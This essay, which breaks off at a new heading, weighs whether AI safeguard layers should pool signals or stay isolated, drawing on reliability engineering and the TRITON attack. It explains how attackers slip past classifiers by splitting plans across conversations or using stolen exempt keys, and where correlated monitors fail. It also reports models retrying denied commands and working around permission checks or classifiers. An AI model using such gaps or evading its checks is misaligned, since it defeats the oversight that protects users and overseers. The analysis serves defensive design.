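# Should AI safeguard layers share signals or stay isolated?

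## What the safeguard layers are and what they could share

Companies that sell access to AI models use several safeguard layers at once. A safeguard layer is a mechanism that can prevent, detect or respond to harmful use or behaviour of an AI system. For example, developers train the model to refuse some requests, smaller AI systems screen its input and output text, other systems search stored records for patterns of abuse, and staff suspend accounts and repair defences that have failed. A signal is anything a layer outputs that another layer could use, such as a score, a flag, a block, a log entry or an account's history.

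The builders of such a service must decide how closely to connect its layers. Pooling means combining signals from several layers, requests or accounts and judging them together. Isolation means deliberately preventing a layer from receiving or depending on another layer's signals, data or credentials. Pooling can help because two weak signals can together give a clear warning. But connecting layers can also spread one layer's mistakes to another or give an intruder a way in.

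### One suspicious request, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks an AI agent, a model that can run commands as well as write text, about weaknesses in a particular company's software. Later, in a separate conversation, the same user asks about remote access and what security tools can detect. This example comes from Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A criminal could ask any of these questions, but network security professionals routinely ask them too.

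The first layer a request reaches is the model's own refusal training, which teaches it to decline certain tasks. This training works on whatever text is in the model's context, normally the current conversation. Its output is the reply, which may be an answer, a refusal or a safer partial answer, and no other system or person has to act on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of them, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran the test without the other layers and used prompts that attacker models had written to beat earlier GPT models, so the figures are useful for comparing the two models but are a poor guide to how often refusal fails in ordinary traffic.

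A classifier, here a separate and usually smaller AI system, also checks the text while the user waits. An input classifier checks only the prompt, while an exchange classifier checks the model's output together with the input that produced it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers that stop Fable 5 from responding when they detect a cybersecurity request. A less capable Claude model then answers automatically, and the service tells the user about the switch.

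A classifier can flag a request without blocking it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes response steering, in which a classifier's flag adds instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the user's words. If the classifier flags a likely attempt to write malware, the main model still writes the reply, but the added instructions steer it away from harm. This is about the plainest case of signal sharing in a deployed service, because the classifier's output becomes part of the main model's input. Response steering works only as far as the model follows the added instructions.

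The next layer is a probe, a small classifier that runs on a model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer) rather than on the text. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, probes need little compute, add minimal delay and may detect problems behind harmless-looking text, though developers generally have to retrain them for each new model. OpenAI uses them on Astra for higher-risk cases. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text streaming to the user while a separate check examines it, then either blocks the reply or lets it continue. SC Media reported that Fable 5 also screens activations first and then applies a classifier. In this arrangement, called a cascade, a layer that needs little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that needs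 more.

If the agent now proposes a command, such as a scan of the company's servers, an action check can examine it before it runs and allow or deny it. The agent receives any denial and has to find another way or stop. Some services also require a person to approve risky steps. OpenAI tested what its models do after a denial from its own action check, auto-review. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 7.3% of runs, mostly by retrying nearly the same command, while Astra never did. Workarounds also occur outside tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring inside the company caught Mythos 5.1 working around classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

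Monitors are meant to catch what the checks in the request's path miss. OpenAI runs one while Astra works, and it takes as input the conversation, the agent's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting). If an alert is serious, the system can pause or end the conversation. Users of ChatGPT and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may then review what happened and decide whether to resume, and corporate customers can route alerts to their own security teams. The agent does not wait for the monitor, so harm can occur before the monitor intervenes, as OpenAI concedes.

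Other monitors work later, on stored logs. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) notes that these can outperform real-time classifiers because they can take longer and use more computation. Anthropic also summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for signs of trouble across an account. This analysis can consider the question about software weaknesses and the question about security tools together, and raise a concern for investigators to follow up. Such monitoring works only if the company still has the logs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing safety systems judge each interaction by itself under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs after processing.

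A rate limit is much cruder. It counts requests or actions over a period, regardless of content, and automatically delays or rejects any above the cap. The Frontier Model Forum mentions rate limits only in passing, among the restrictions that keep a model away from sensitive systems. Rate limits can slow an attacker who works by trial and error, but perhaps not by much. In a public challenge on an early version of Anthropic's classifiers, successful testers needed at least 40 rounds of feedback on one question, and many honest users would send 40 messages in a day.

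Account enforcement acts on the flags and behaviour an account has accumulated over time. At OpenAI, an account that crosses a risk threshold may go to a deeper automated review and in some cases to a human reviewer. The outcome can be extra monitoring, tighter blocking, loss of access to some capabilities or a ban. Enforcement can also affect the first layer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity help for accounts OpenAI rates as higher risk. The user in the example could therefore ask the same question a week later and get a different answer if the account's rating had changed.

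Incident response begins when somebody learns that the other layers have failed. People then use bug reports, threat intelligence and alerts to make repairs. According to Anthropic's 2025 report, adjusting a classifier takes one to ten days in many cases, while new defence techniques take weeks to months. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a case in which Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, the US government responded with export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one.

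### Two kinds of error, and why defenders stack layers

A miss is a harmful case that a layer lets through, and a false positive is a harmless case that a layer flags or blocks. Making a given classifier's threshold stricter reduces misses but increases false positives. Anthropic deliberately accepts more false positives by setting its classifiers to trigger on a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign.

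The nonprofit SecureBio measured both errors when it tested the biology safeguards on OpenAI's models. Astra, with its safeguards on, failed to refuse 17.1% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, down from 33.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. A better classifier can ease this tradeoff. Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer cases in which a biology question went to a weaker model. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful content, but did not publish a miss rate alongside the 85% figure.

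Since no single layer gets both errors near zero, defenders stack several. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of harmful cases. If their misses are independent, the joint miss rate, which is the share of harmful cases that every layer in a stack misses, is only 10% × 10% = 1%. But if the second layer misses exactly the cases that the first one misses, the joint miss rate stays at 10%, and the second layer catches nothing that the first one missed. Correlated failure, in which layers miss the same cases more often than chance would produce, puts the joint miss rate somewhere between those figures.

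False positives, by contrast, increase when the layers' errors are unrelated. If either layer can block a request and each wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, together they block almost 4% of harmless requests (1 − 0.98²) when their errors are unrelated, but only 2% when their errors are identical. Layers that differ from each other are therefore better for catching attackers but somewhat worse for honest users.

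### Five things that layers can share

Whether safeguard layers fail together depends on what they share, which can include more than signals. The simplest thing they can share is input data. For example, refusal training and an exchange classifier may both use only the current conversation, so if an attacker splits a plan across two conversations, both layers lack the other half.

Layers can also share an underlying model or training data. Anthropic's classifiers are prompted or specially fine-tuned Claude models, so a gap in what Claude models understand could show up in both the main model and its classifiers. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers and offline safeguards to "decorrelate" them.

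Run-time signals are the flags and scores that pass between layers while the service operates. Response steering and the stricter refusals for risky accounts both use these signals. OpenAI has also tested Astra with "safety context", which combines safety signals from several conversations, on self-harm and violence cases where the danger isn't clear from any single message.

Shared credentials and infrastructure are easier to overlook. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from its real-time classifiers, and it pays outside firms to watch for leaked access keys, especially those of exempt organisations. An attacker who stole an exempt customer's key would escape the classifiers, and the misuse would appear on a trusted customer's record, so one lost credential would weaken two layers. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Missing infrastructure can also weaken safeguards. Some requests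 to Astra carry no lasting conversation identifier, so OpenAI's monitor can raise alerts about them but cannot link them together or pause the conversation automatically.

Finally, layers share the staff who respond to what they flag. If the same few investigators handle monitor alerts, account reviews and jailbreak reports, many false alarms from one source will delay their work on the others, even if the layers' software is separate.

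Sharing a model is different from sharing signals. Consider two layers, a chatbot's trained refusal and a classifier that checks the chatbot's replies. If the developer makes the classifier by fine-tuning a copy of the chatbot, a disguise that fools the chatbot has a fair chance of fooling the classifier, even if no signals pass between them. If the developer instead builds the classifier from an unrelated model and uses its flags for response steering, every flag changes what the chatbot does, even though the layers run on separate models. Removing one kind of link therefore does not remove the other. Anthropic's 2025 description includes both, since Claude models guard Claude and their flags can steer it.

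### Three positions and six disagreements

Advocates of pooling want layers to combine their signals, because some attacks can be detected only that way. Advocates of isolation want to keep layers separate, so that a blind spot, error or compromise in one layer does not spread to the others. A third position would allow only limited one-way signals, which give the receiver no way to change how the sending layer works.

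The three part on six points:

1. Do AI safeguards already fail together? If layers built on similar models and data miss the same attacks anyway, cutting the signals between them protects less than it appears to.
2. How much more does a layer catch when it sees what others see? Pooling has costs, and a small gain would not cover them.
3. Can an attacker exploit the links between layers? A layer that trusts another layer's output has one more input for an attacker to manipulate.
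4. Do mistakes spread when layers share signals? A false positive that ends with one blocked reply is a nuisance, but the same flag on an account's record could make every later layer harsher.
5. Should alerts be used to train models and other safeguards? Such training might close the gap that an alert exposed, or it might teach a model to avoid the alert and keep the behaviour.
6. Who should hold the pooled records? Linking requests over time means that somebody has to keep something about them, and many business customers have paid for a service that keeps nothing.

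## The case for pooling signals

The main argument for pooling is that some misuse can't be detected from any single request. OpenAI and Anthropic both argued this in 2026, and network security engineers had built systems on the same idea years earlier. Probability theory explains why pooling can work. Several weak signals can add up to a strong one if they don't all share the same error.

### Misuse that no single request reveals

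Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. A safeguard that analyses each interaction separately and then discards it would miss the pattern. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who rewords the same prompt hundreds of times to find a version that gets past the safeguards. A few hundred variations from one account look like an attack, even though each may look like an oddly worded question on its own. Espionage and extortion campaigns are harder to recognise because their steps differ. According to Anthropic, they surface only when classifiers can "zoom out across many requests".

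Stolen credentials are another example. An intruder who uses a company's access key looks like that company to most layers. The clue is a change in the account's behaviour, which a layer can't detect without a record of earlier behaviour.

OpenAI makes much the same argument and extends it to AI agents. An agent may drift from its user's wishes during a long task, for example by continuing to act after the user has told it to stop. The action might be harmless in itself and wrong only because of the earlier instruction. OpenAI adds that wider context helps distinguish legitimate activity from misuse, so pooling could reduce false alarms for honest users as well as catch attackers.

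The two companies at first took different positions on who should hold the records, but both saw a need to look across interactions. Anthropic was willing to keep business customers' data for 30 days even though it predicted, in a risk report that Axios quoted, that doing so would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success". This is good evidence that Anthropic believes the argument, though not that the argument is right.

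Better evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes investigations of biology research on its service. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on a virus. The research could have helped vaccine developers, and the application suggested that civilians would do it, but the work was to take place at a military institute. This combination of content and institution led Anthropic to investigate further, and its investigators found a platform that the block alone would not have revealed. The platform served dozens of life scientists, disguised where its traffic came from, and fell back on a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

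In another case, a user had Claude draft a whole grant application in about an hour. The classifiers let it through because its stated aim was to weaken a virus. But someone had created the account with a randomly generated email address, and it logged in through proxies (relay servers) shared with a network of fake accounts Anthropic had already banned. The account turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic concludes that in highly technical fields, where the same request can serve a cure or a weapon, a classifier alone cannot allow the benefit and prevent the harm. The company also wants signals about accounts and institutions, and enough retained data to identify misuse.

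These cases show that combined signals can expose who is using a service and how they hide. They are much weaker evidence of how many attacks pooling stops, because Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and does not assert that the scientists intended harm. The platform's operator also returned within days of the bans. Alarming signals can also point mainly to harmless work. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

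### How weak signals add up

Such results are normal when harmful cases are rare. To see why, it helps to use odds, the number of harmful cases for each harmless one. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, the odds before any layer has checked it are 1 to 9,999. Each signal then changes the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the signal occurs in harmful cases than in harmless ones:

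posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of signal 1 × likelihood ratio of signal 2 × …

The formula holds if the signals are independent given whether the request is harmful. This means a flag from one layer doesn't change the chance of a flag from another, either among harmless requests or among harmful ones.

Suppose that an exchange classifier, a probe and a monitor each flag 60% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. Each flag then has a likelihood ratio of 60 / 2 = 30. If the classifier flags a request and the other layers' results are unknown, the odds of harm rise from 1:9,999 to 30:9,999, a probability of about 0.3%, which is far too low to justify suspending an account. If the probe also flags it, the combined ratio is 30 × 30 = 900 and the probability is about 8%. If all three flag it, the probability is about 73%.

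A missing flag is also evidence. Each detector fails to flag 40% of harmful requests and 98% of harmless ones, so each missing flag multiplies the odds of harm by about 0.41. If the classifier flags a request but the probe and the monitor do not, the probability of harm falls from 0.3% to about 0.05%. A service that pools its signals could let the request through, whereas a classifier acting alone would have to block it or loosen its threshold for all users.

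The table compares four rules for blocking, using the same three detectors.

| Block the request if | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Chance that a blocked request is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| the classifier flags it | 60% | 2% | 0.3% |
| any of the three flags it | 94% | 5.9% | 0.16% |
| at least two flag it | 65% | 0.12% | 5% |
| all three flag it | 22% | 0.0008% | 73% |

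Compared with the single classifier, the "at least two" rule blocks slightly more of the harmful requests and about one seventeenth as many of the harmless ones. The layers are no better than before, so the whole improvement comes from judging their flags together. The 73% figure is less impressive than it looks, since a service that blocked only requests flagged by all three layers would miss more than three quarters of the harmful ones.

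Layers that cannot share signals have to use the "any of the three" rule, because each can act only on what it detects itself. Under this rule, more layers mean more harmless requests blocked. If seven layers each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, together they block 6.8% of them when their errors are unrelated, and 7% if no two layers block the same harmless request. In a million requests, the service would block about 68,000 harmless ones to stop at most 100 harmful ones. To hold the total at 1%, the developer would have to cut each layer's false positive rate to about 0.14%. Each layer would then need stronger evidence to block a request, and would miss more attacks.

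### Catching what no single threshold catches

Pooling also lets a service use evidence that is too weak to justify a block on its own. Suppose 1 account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker who splits a plan into five requests, each 8 times as common among attackers as among other users. After one request, the probability that the account belongs to an attacker is 0.08%. A service that blocked at that level would block about 1,250 honest users for each attacker, so no sensible threshold for single requests would stop this plan. But if the five requests are independent evidence, together they are 8⁵ = 32,768 times as common among attackers, and the probability rises to about 77%.

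The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, makes the point general. For any false positive rate a service will tolerate, no rule based on its signals catches more harmful cases than blocking those with the highest joint likelihood ratios. Letting each layer block by its own threshold is one such rule, so it can at best match the pooled one. This is a very strong argument for pooling if accurate detection is the only goal.

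However, the lemma assumes the developer knows the joint ratio. Estimating it requires harmful cases with every layer's signal attached, and such cases are rare. Developers can write test attacks instead, but real attackers may behave differently.

### Flags that repeat each other

A developer who doesn't know the joint likelihood ratio may multiply the separate ones, which can greatly overstate the probability of harm if the layers share false positives. Suppose the probe still flags 2% of harmless requests overall, but 40% of those the classifier has already flagged, perhaps because both react to the same technical vocabulary. If it still flags 60% of the harmful requests that the classifier has flagged, its flag has a likelihood ratio of 60 / 40 = 1.5 instead of 30. Two flags then mean a 0.45% probability of harm, hardly more than one flag does. A service that assumed independence would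 estimate 8%, about 18 times too high.

The same problem affects signals that build up over time. A long record of suspicious requests is strong evidence only if few honest users have a similar one. In the five-request example, an honest penetration tester, who attacks a client's systems with permission, might well send all five requests in a normal week. If half of the honest users who send one of them go on to send the other four, those four requests together can at most double the odds that the account belongs to an attacker. The probability is then at most about 0.16%, instead of 77%. Anthropic and OpenAI are surely right that some attacks are visible only across interactions, but the same is true of some ordinary jobs.

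An additional signal is most useful when it comes from a different kind of source. The proxies in Anthropic's reseller case are an example, because a biologist's choice of words has no obvious effect on which relay server an account uses. A second classifier reading the same text would probably have added less. If a monitor receives the classifier's flag before reaching its own verdict, the flag may be part of the reason it agrees, and multiplying the two ratios would then count the classifier's evidence twice. Layers can avoid this by judging separately and pooling their verdicts afterwards. How often real safeguards repeat each other's errors has to be measured.

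### Pooling in network security

Companies have pooled signals in this way to protect their own networks. The older approach was to check people at the edge of the network and trust whoever got in, so an intruder could then move around freely. Under the newer approach, zero trust, an organisation trusts no user or device merely for being inside the network, and it evaluates requests for access on current evidence. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) describes this approach for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

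The central component is a policy engine, which decides whether to grant access. Suppose an employee's laptop requests access to the personnel database. An enforcement point in front of the database forwards the request to the policy engine. The engine combines the employee's role with the state of the laptop, such as whether it has the latest security updates, intelligence about current attacks, and logs of network activity. Another component, the policy administrator, then opens or refuses the connection, and can cut it later if a security alert arrives.

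Some policy engines grant access only if a request meets every criterion on a list. Others give each source of evidence a weight, add up a score and compare it with a threshold for the database or file requested. A request that falls short may still get partial access, such as permission to read a file but not change it. Some engines evaluate each request by itself, while others also use the person's recent history. Rose and colleagues give the example of a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day and suddenly asks for more than 100. The employee is allowed to open staff records, so an engine that evaluated each request by itself could approve them all, while an engine with access to the history could send an alert. Rose and colleagues say a policy engine should ideally use history, though not every organisation has the infrastructure for it.

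The comparison with AI services is useful but imperfect. Rose and colleagues say their principles cover work within an organisation or with its partners, not anonymous public or consumer-facing services. An employer knows roughly what a human resources job involves, but an AI provider knows much less about what is normal for a customer who asks about tax one day and computer viruses the next. The comparison works better for corporate customers, whose agents may do similar work every day. Rose and colleagues expect that even inside one organisation, the system will need a period of tuning, during which it may refuse requests it should approve.

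Zero trust gets harder when several organisations are involved. Many people use one company's login to sign in to services that other companies run, and may stay logged in for days or weeks. The OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards body, points out that those services had no way to receive security updates after the login. In September 2025 it approved three specifications meant to let services receive these updates, and it says Apple, IBM and Okta are among the adopters.

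*OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines how the updates are sent. A transmitter sends a receiver a short message that identifies the sender, the subject and what has happened. The subject can be a user, a device, a session or a whole customer organisation. The transmitter can push messages as events occur, or the receiver can collect them. Depending on the deployment, a message can be merely information, a reason for further checks or an order that the receiver must enforce. Each receiver can combine the messages with its own evidence, so systems can pool signals without a central policy engine.

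The messages follow a companion standard, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), which defines events such as a revoked session, a changed password or a device that no longer meets security rules. If a company's device manager detects that a laptop no longer complies, it can notify the email service and the file store, and each can end the laptop's session. Another type of message reports a change in risk level. The transmitter may have analysed many signals, but it sends only a rating of low, medium or high, preferably with a reason. This keeps the message short and reveals little about the user. However, it doesn't give the receiver a likelihood ratio, because "high" is hard to weigh without knowing how often the transmitter gives that rating to harmless users.

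The framework offers some protection against counting evidence twice. If a single theft leads to both a revoked session and a changed password, the transmitter can put the same identifier on both messages to show they share a cause. A receiver can then treat them as one piece of evidence. This works when the transmitter knows about the common cause, but two AI classifiers that make the same mistake because they learned from similar data would send their flags without a shared identifier.

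## The case for keeping layers separate

Advocates of isolation see two classifiers making the same mistake as the main danger, while a developer who wants to pool their flags sees it as a nuisance. A stack of layers is much safer than one layer only if the layers fail in different cases, and anything they share, whether a model, a flag or a password, might make them fail in the same ones. The best-developed version of this argument comes from nuclear and chemical engineers, who have worked on the problem since the 1970s.

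### The multiplication argument

If two layers each miss 10% of harmful cases, together they miss 1% when their misses are independent and 10% when their misses are identical. This tenfold gap grows with each added layer. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) compares a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent, they all fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, they fail 10% of the time, ten times as often as the single technique.

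A mediocre layer that differs from the others can add more protection than a good layer that resembles them. Suppose a service already has a classifier that misses 10% of harmful requests. A second classifier misses only 5%, but because it was trained on similar data, it misses 40% of the requests that got past the first. Adding it lowers the joint miss rate to 4%. A cruder check misses 20% of harmful requests, including 20% of those the first classifier misses, so adding it instead lowers the joint miss rate to 2%.

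Sharing signals can make safeguard layers less independent. Suppose a classifier and a monitor each miss 10% of harmful requests, and their errors are independent, so both miss 1%. The developer then shows the monitor the classifier's verdict, which makes the monitor less likely to flag requests the classifier has passed. If the monitor now misses 30% of the harmful requests that the classifier missed, the joint miss rate rises to 3%, even though the monitor may have become more accurate on ordinary traffic.

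### The beta-factor model

Real layers are neither fully independent nor identical, so reliability engineers estimate how much of their failure is shared. The commonest method is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define β as the fraction of a component's failures that come from a common cause. If each of two redundant components fails with probability p, both fail with a probability of about

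(1 − β)²p² + βp

The first term is the probability that both components fail at the same time for separate reasons, and the second is the probability that a shared cause disables both. With p = 1% and β = 10%, the first term is 0.008% and the second is 0.1%. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the 0.01% expected if the failures were independent.

Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared cause, so adding more copies of the same component does little to reduce it. A third copy reduces the total only from 0.11% to 0.10%, while making the two original components different enough to lower β from 10% to 1% reduces it to 0.02%. Shared causes also multiply the joint miss rate by more when each layer misses fewer cases. If each layer misses 10% of cases, a β of 10% raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 1.8%, but if each misses 0.1%, it raises the joint rate to about a hundred times the rate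 for independent layers.

The model crudely assumes that a shared cause disables every component, which is too pessimistic for a large stack where one disguise might fool two layers out of five. Fleming's version also assumed identical components. β is also hard to estimate. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist of 37 questions that yields values from 0.5% to 5% for controllers and from 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores look arbitrary. Field experience suggests the usual values are too low. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) derived higher values than the handbook's from maintenance records at six facilities. No handbook lists β for a refusal-trained model and its classifier, though researchers have begun to measure how often AI safeguards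 fail together.

Engineers look for coupling factors, the shared properties that expose several components to one cause of failure. Rausand and Lundteigen's examples include the same design, software, staff, procedures and location. AI safeguards built on one company's models and run by one team have several of these. Rausand and Lundteigen treat failures that spread from one component to another as a separate problem. Advocates of isolation usually want to use a different model for each layer, which helps with common causes, and to cut the signals between layers, which helps stop failures from spreading.

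### Which layers deserve credit

Chemical companies apply this reasoning through layers of protection analysis, a method they developed in the 1990s. An analyst estimates how often a fault would start an accident, multiplies that by the probability that each protective layer fails, and compares the result with a target. According to slides from HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), part of Britain's safety regulator, the analyst can count a layer in this calculation only if it is independent of the initiating fault and of the other layers.

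Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, works through a petrol tank like the one that overflowed and exploded at Buncefield, England, in 2005. The tank has a gauge, which operators use to decide when to stop filling. It also has three protective layers:

- an alarm in the control room, which takes its reading from the gauge
- a worker outside who checks the level by other means
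- an automatic shut-off with its own sensor

Chambers assumes each of the three layers fails one time in ten. If somebody opens the valves to the wrong tank, which he estimates would happen once in four years, all three layers can still work, and together they cut the risk by a factor of 1,000. But if the gauge sticks, the alarm won't sound either, so the analyst counts only the other two layers, which cut the risk by a factor of only 100. Counting all three would underestimate the danger from a stuck gauge tenfold.

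The same alarm therefore gets full credit as protection against one fault and none against another. A developer could assess an AI service this way, one type of attack at a time, and might find that only two of a service's seven layers count for a given attack. Refusal training and a classifier that checks individual exchanges would get no credit against a plan split across several conversations, and real-time classifiers would get none against someone using a key stolen from a customer who is exempt from them.

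### The dispute over integrated safety systems

A chemical plant normally has a control system, which runs the process, and a safety system, which shuts it down when it becomes dangerous. The international standard IEC 61511 covers how separate the two must be. Creef quotes the relevant clauses from the American edition in *Diversity and Independence with Regard to BPCS and SIS Systems*. Under clause 9.5, designers are to check that common-cause failures among the protective layers and the control system are rare enough. Clause 11.2.4 requires the control system to be separate and independent enough not to compromise the safety system. A note allows the two systems to exchange operating information if doing so does not compromise the safety system.

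Engineers have argued for decades about how much separation a plant's control and safety systems need. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) describes four arrangements. In an air-gapped plant, the two systems have no connection. In an interfaced plant, a simple data link joins them. In an integrated plant, they have separate controllers but share a network and often a programming workstation. In a common plant, a single controller does both jobs.

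Supporters of integration argue that it is cheaper, and some of those covered in Automation World's *The Great Safety Debate* put the saving at 30% or more of the total cost of ownership. In Process Engineering's *Open to cyber attack* (2010), a Siemens consultant says that a single display helps operators monitor the plant. He also doubts that air gaps work in real workplaces, where staff carry files across on memory sticks and may grow careless because they believe the safety system is isolated.

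Creef replies that integration brings back the coupling factors that separate suppliers used to avoid. A bug in a shared programming tool or one engineer's mistake could damage both systems. A certificate for the safety system doesn't settle this, since it covers only that system. Creef works for HIMA, which sells safety systems, so both he and the Siemens consultant have products to defend. But the engineer William Goble pointed out, at a panel covered in Control Global's *Panel Debates Virtues of Integrated, Interfaced Safety Systems*, that buying two boxes from two vendors doesn't guarantee independence. Software engineers had a similar problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program.

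The 61508 Association also gives reasons for separation that have little to do with simultaneous failure. Plants change their control systems far more often than their safety systems, and separation lets them do so without disturbing the safety system or repeating its assessment. The same reasoning applies well to AI. If a monitor takes a classifier's score as an input, retraining the classifier also changes the monitor's behaviour, so the developer has to test both again. Anthropic often adjusts its classifiers within days, so this could add a lot of testing.

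### The TRITON attack

The Association warns that cyber risk rises with integration. Attackers had demonstrated this risk a few months earlier, in 2017, by installing malware known as TRITON on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment of a programmer at a Russian military research institute, who allegedly worked with others to design the malware to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal. Instead it caused a fault, and the safety system shut the plant down twice. According to MITRE's *Triton Safety Instrumented System Attack*, a shutdown of this kind exposed the attack.

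The attackers reached the plant's safety system through its control system. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* reports that the plant had partly integrated the two. This is strong evidence for separation. The link existed for the plant's convenience, and it gave an intruder in the control system a path to the system meant to work when the control system failed.

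The plant did have one physical barrier. Cisco's *How does Triton attack Triconex industrial safety systems?* explains that the controllers accept new programs only when a key on the machine is turned to "PROGRAM". With the key in its normal running position, the attackers could not have loaded their code. Separation therefore depends on people maintaining it every day, even when leaving the key turned would be more convenient.

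Later tests support physical barriers but complicate the case against integration. *Project 12 Safety Instrumentation Final Report* (Tinnel and Lindqvist, 2021) describes four assessments of commercial safety instruments, such as gas detectors and valve controls. Testers easily got past the instruments' software protections. Only a hardware switch fully prevented unauthorised changes, and only a third of the sampled devices had one. The report also compares two ways of connecting instruments to the computer that manages them. The more integrated design, which ran the connection through the safety system with that system's protections switched on, was safer than using a separate device, because the safety system checked commands and the separate device passed them all along unchecked.

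### Do alignment techniques share weaknesses?

Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether methods for making AI safe are as independent as this kind of engineering requires. They compare seven alignment techniques, which are ways of building or training an AI so that it doesn't cause harm. They released the analysis as a preprint, then presented it at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

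Three of the techniques train a model on feedback, which comes from people in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), from another AI in RLAIF, and from a weaker supervisor in weak-to-strong generalisation. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs and uses the results to train a stronger one. Representation engineering finds and alters the activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

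Dung and Mai then consider seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing:

- **Cost:** the technique sacrifices so much performance or money that developers won't use it.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate against the people overseeing them.
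- **Emergent misalignment:** narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- **Evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalisation:** what a model learns in alignment training leads to dangerous behaviour in new situations.

They judge each of the 49 combinations by argument, without experiments. For example, they judge RLHF vulnerable on capability because people can't reliably reward true statements once a model's statements are too advanced for them to check. Their verdicts are below.

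| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | safe | prone | prone | safe | prone | prone | prone |
| RLAIF | safe | prone | prone | prone | prone | prone | prone |
| Weak-to-strong | safe | prone | prone | prone | prone | prone | prone |
| Debate | unclear | prone | safe | prone | prone | prone | prone |
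| Representation engineering | safe | safe | prone | safe | safe | safe | prone |
| Scientist AI | prone | unclear | safe | unclear | safe | safe | safe |
| Iterated amplification | prone | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | prone |

The three feedback methods are cheap and fit current training practice, but they share nearly all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone is very risky. They recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, because the two have few weaknesses in common, and public funding for Scientist AI, which companies may find too costly. They also recommend more work on generalisation, since every technique except Scientist AI is prone to generalisation failures. They would often favour a technique that fails in different conditions from the others, even over one that fails less often but in the same conditions.

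They call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain", and their own discussion casts doubt on some of the verdicts. For instance, the table lists iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but they acknowledge in the discussion that both could occur. A yes-or-no verdict also can't provide a value for β, because two techniques may share a weakness that rarely matters.

The analysis supports diversity among layers better than it supports isolation. RLHF and RLAIF exchange no flags or scores while a service is running. They overlap because they rely on similar training and assumptions, and cutting signals between layers would not change either. Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring, which they consider a promising addition because it works very differently. Most of the methods they compare would affect only the model itself, which is the first layer of a deployed service.

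### An adversary who looks for the gaps

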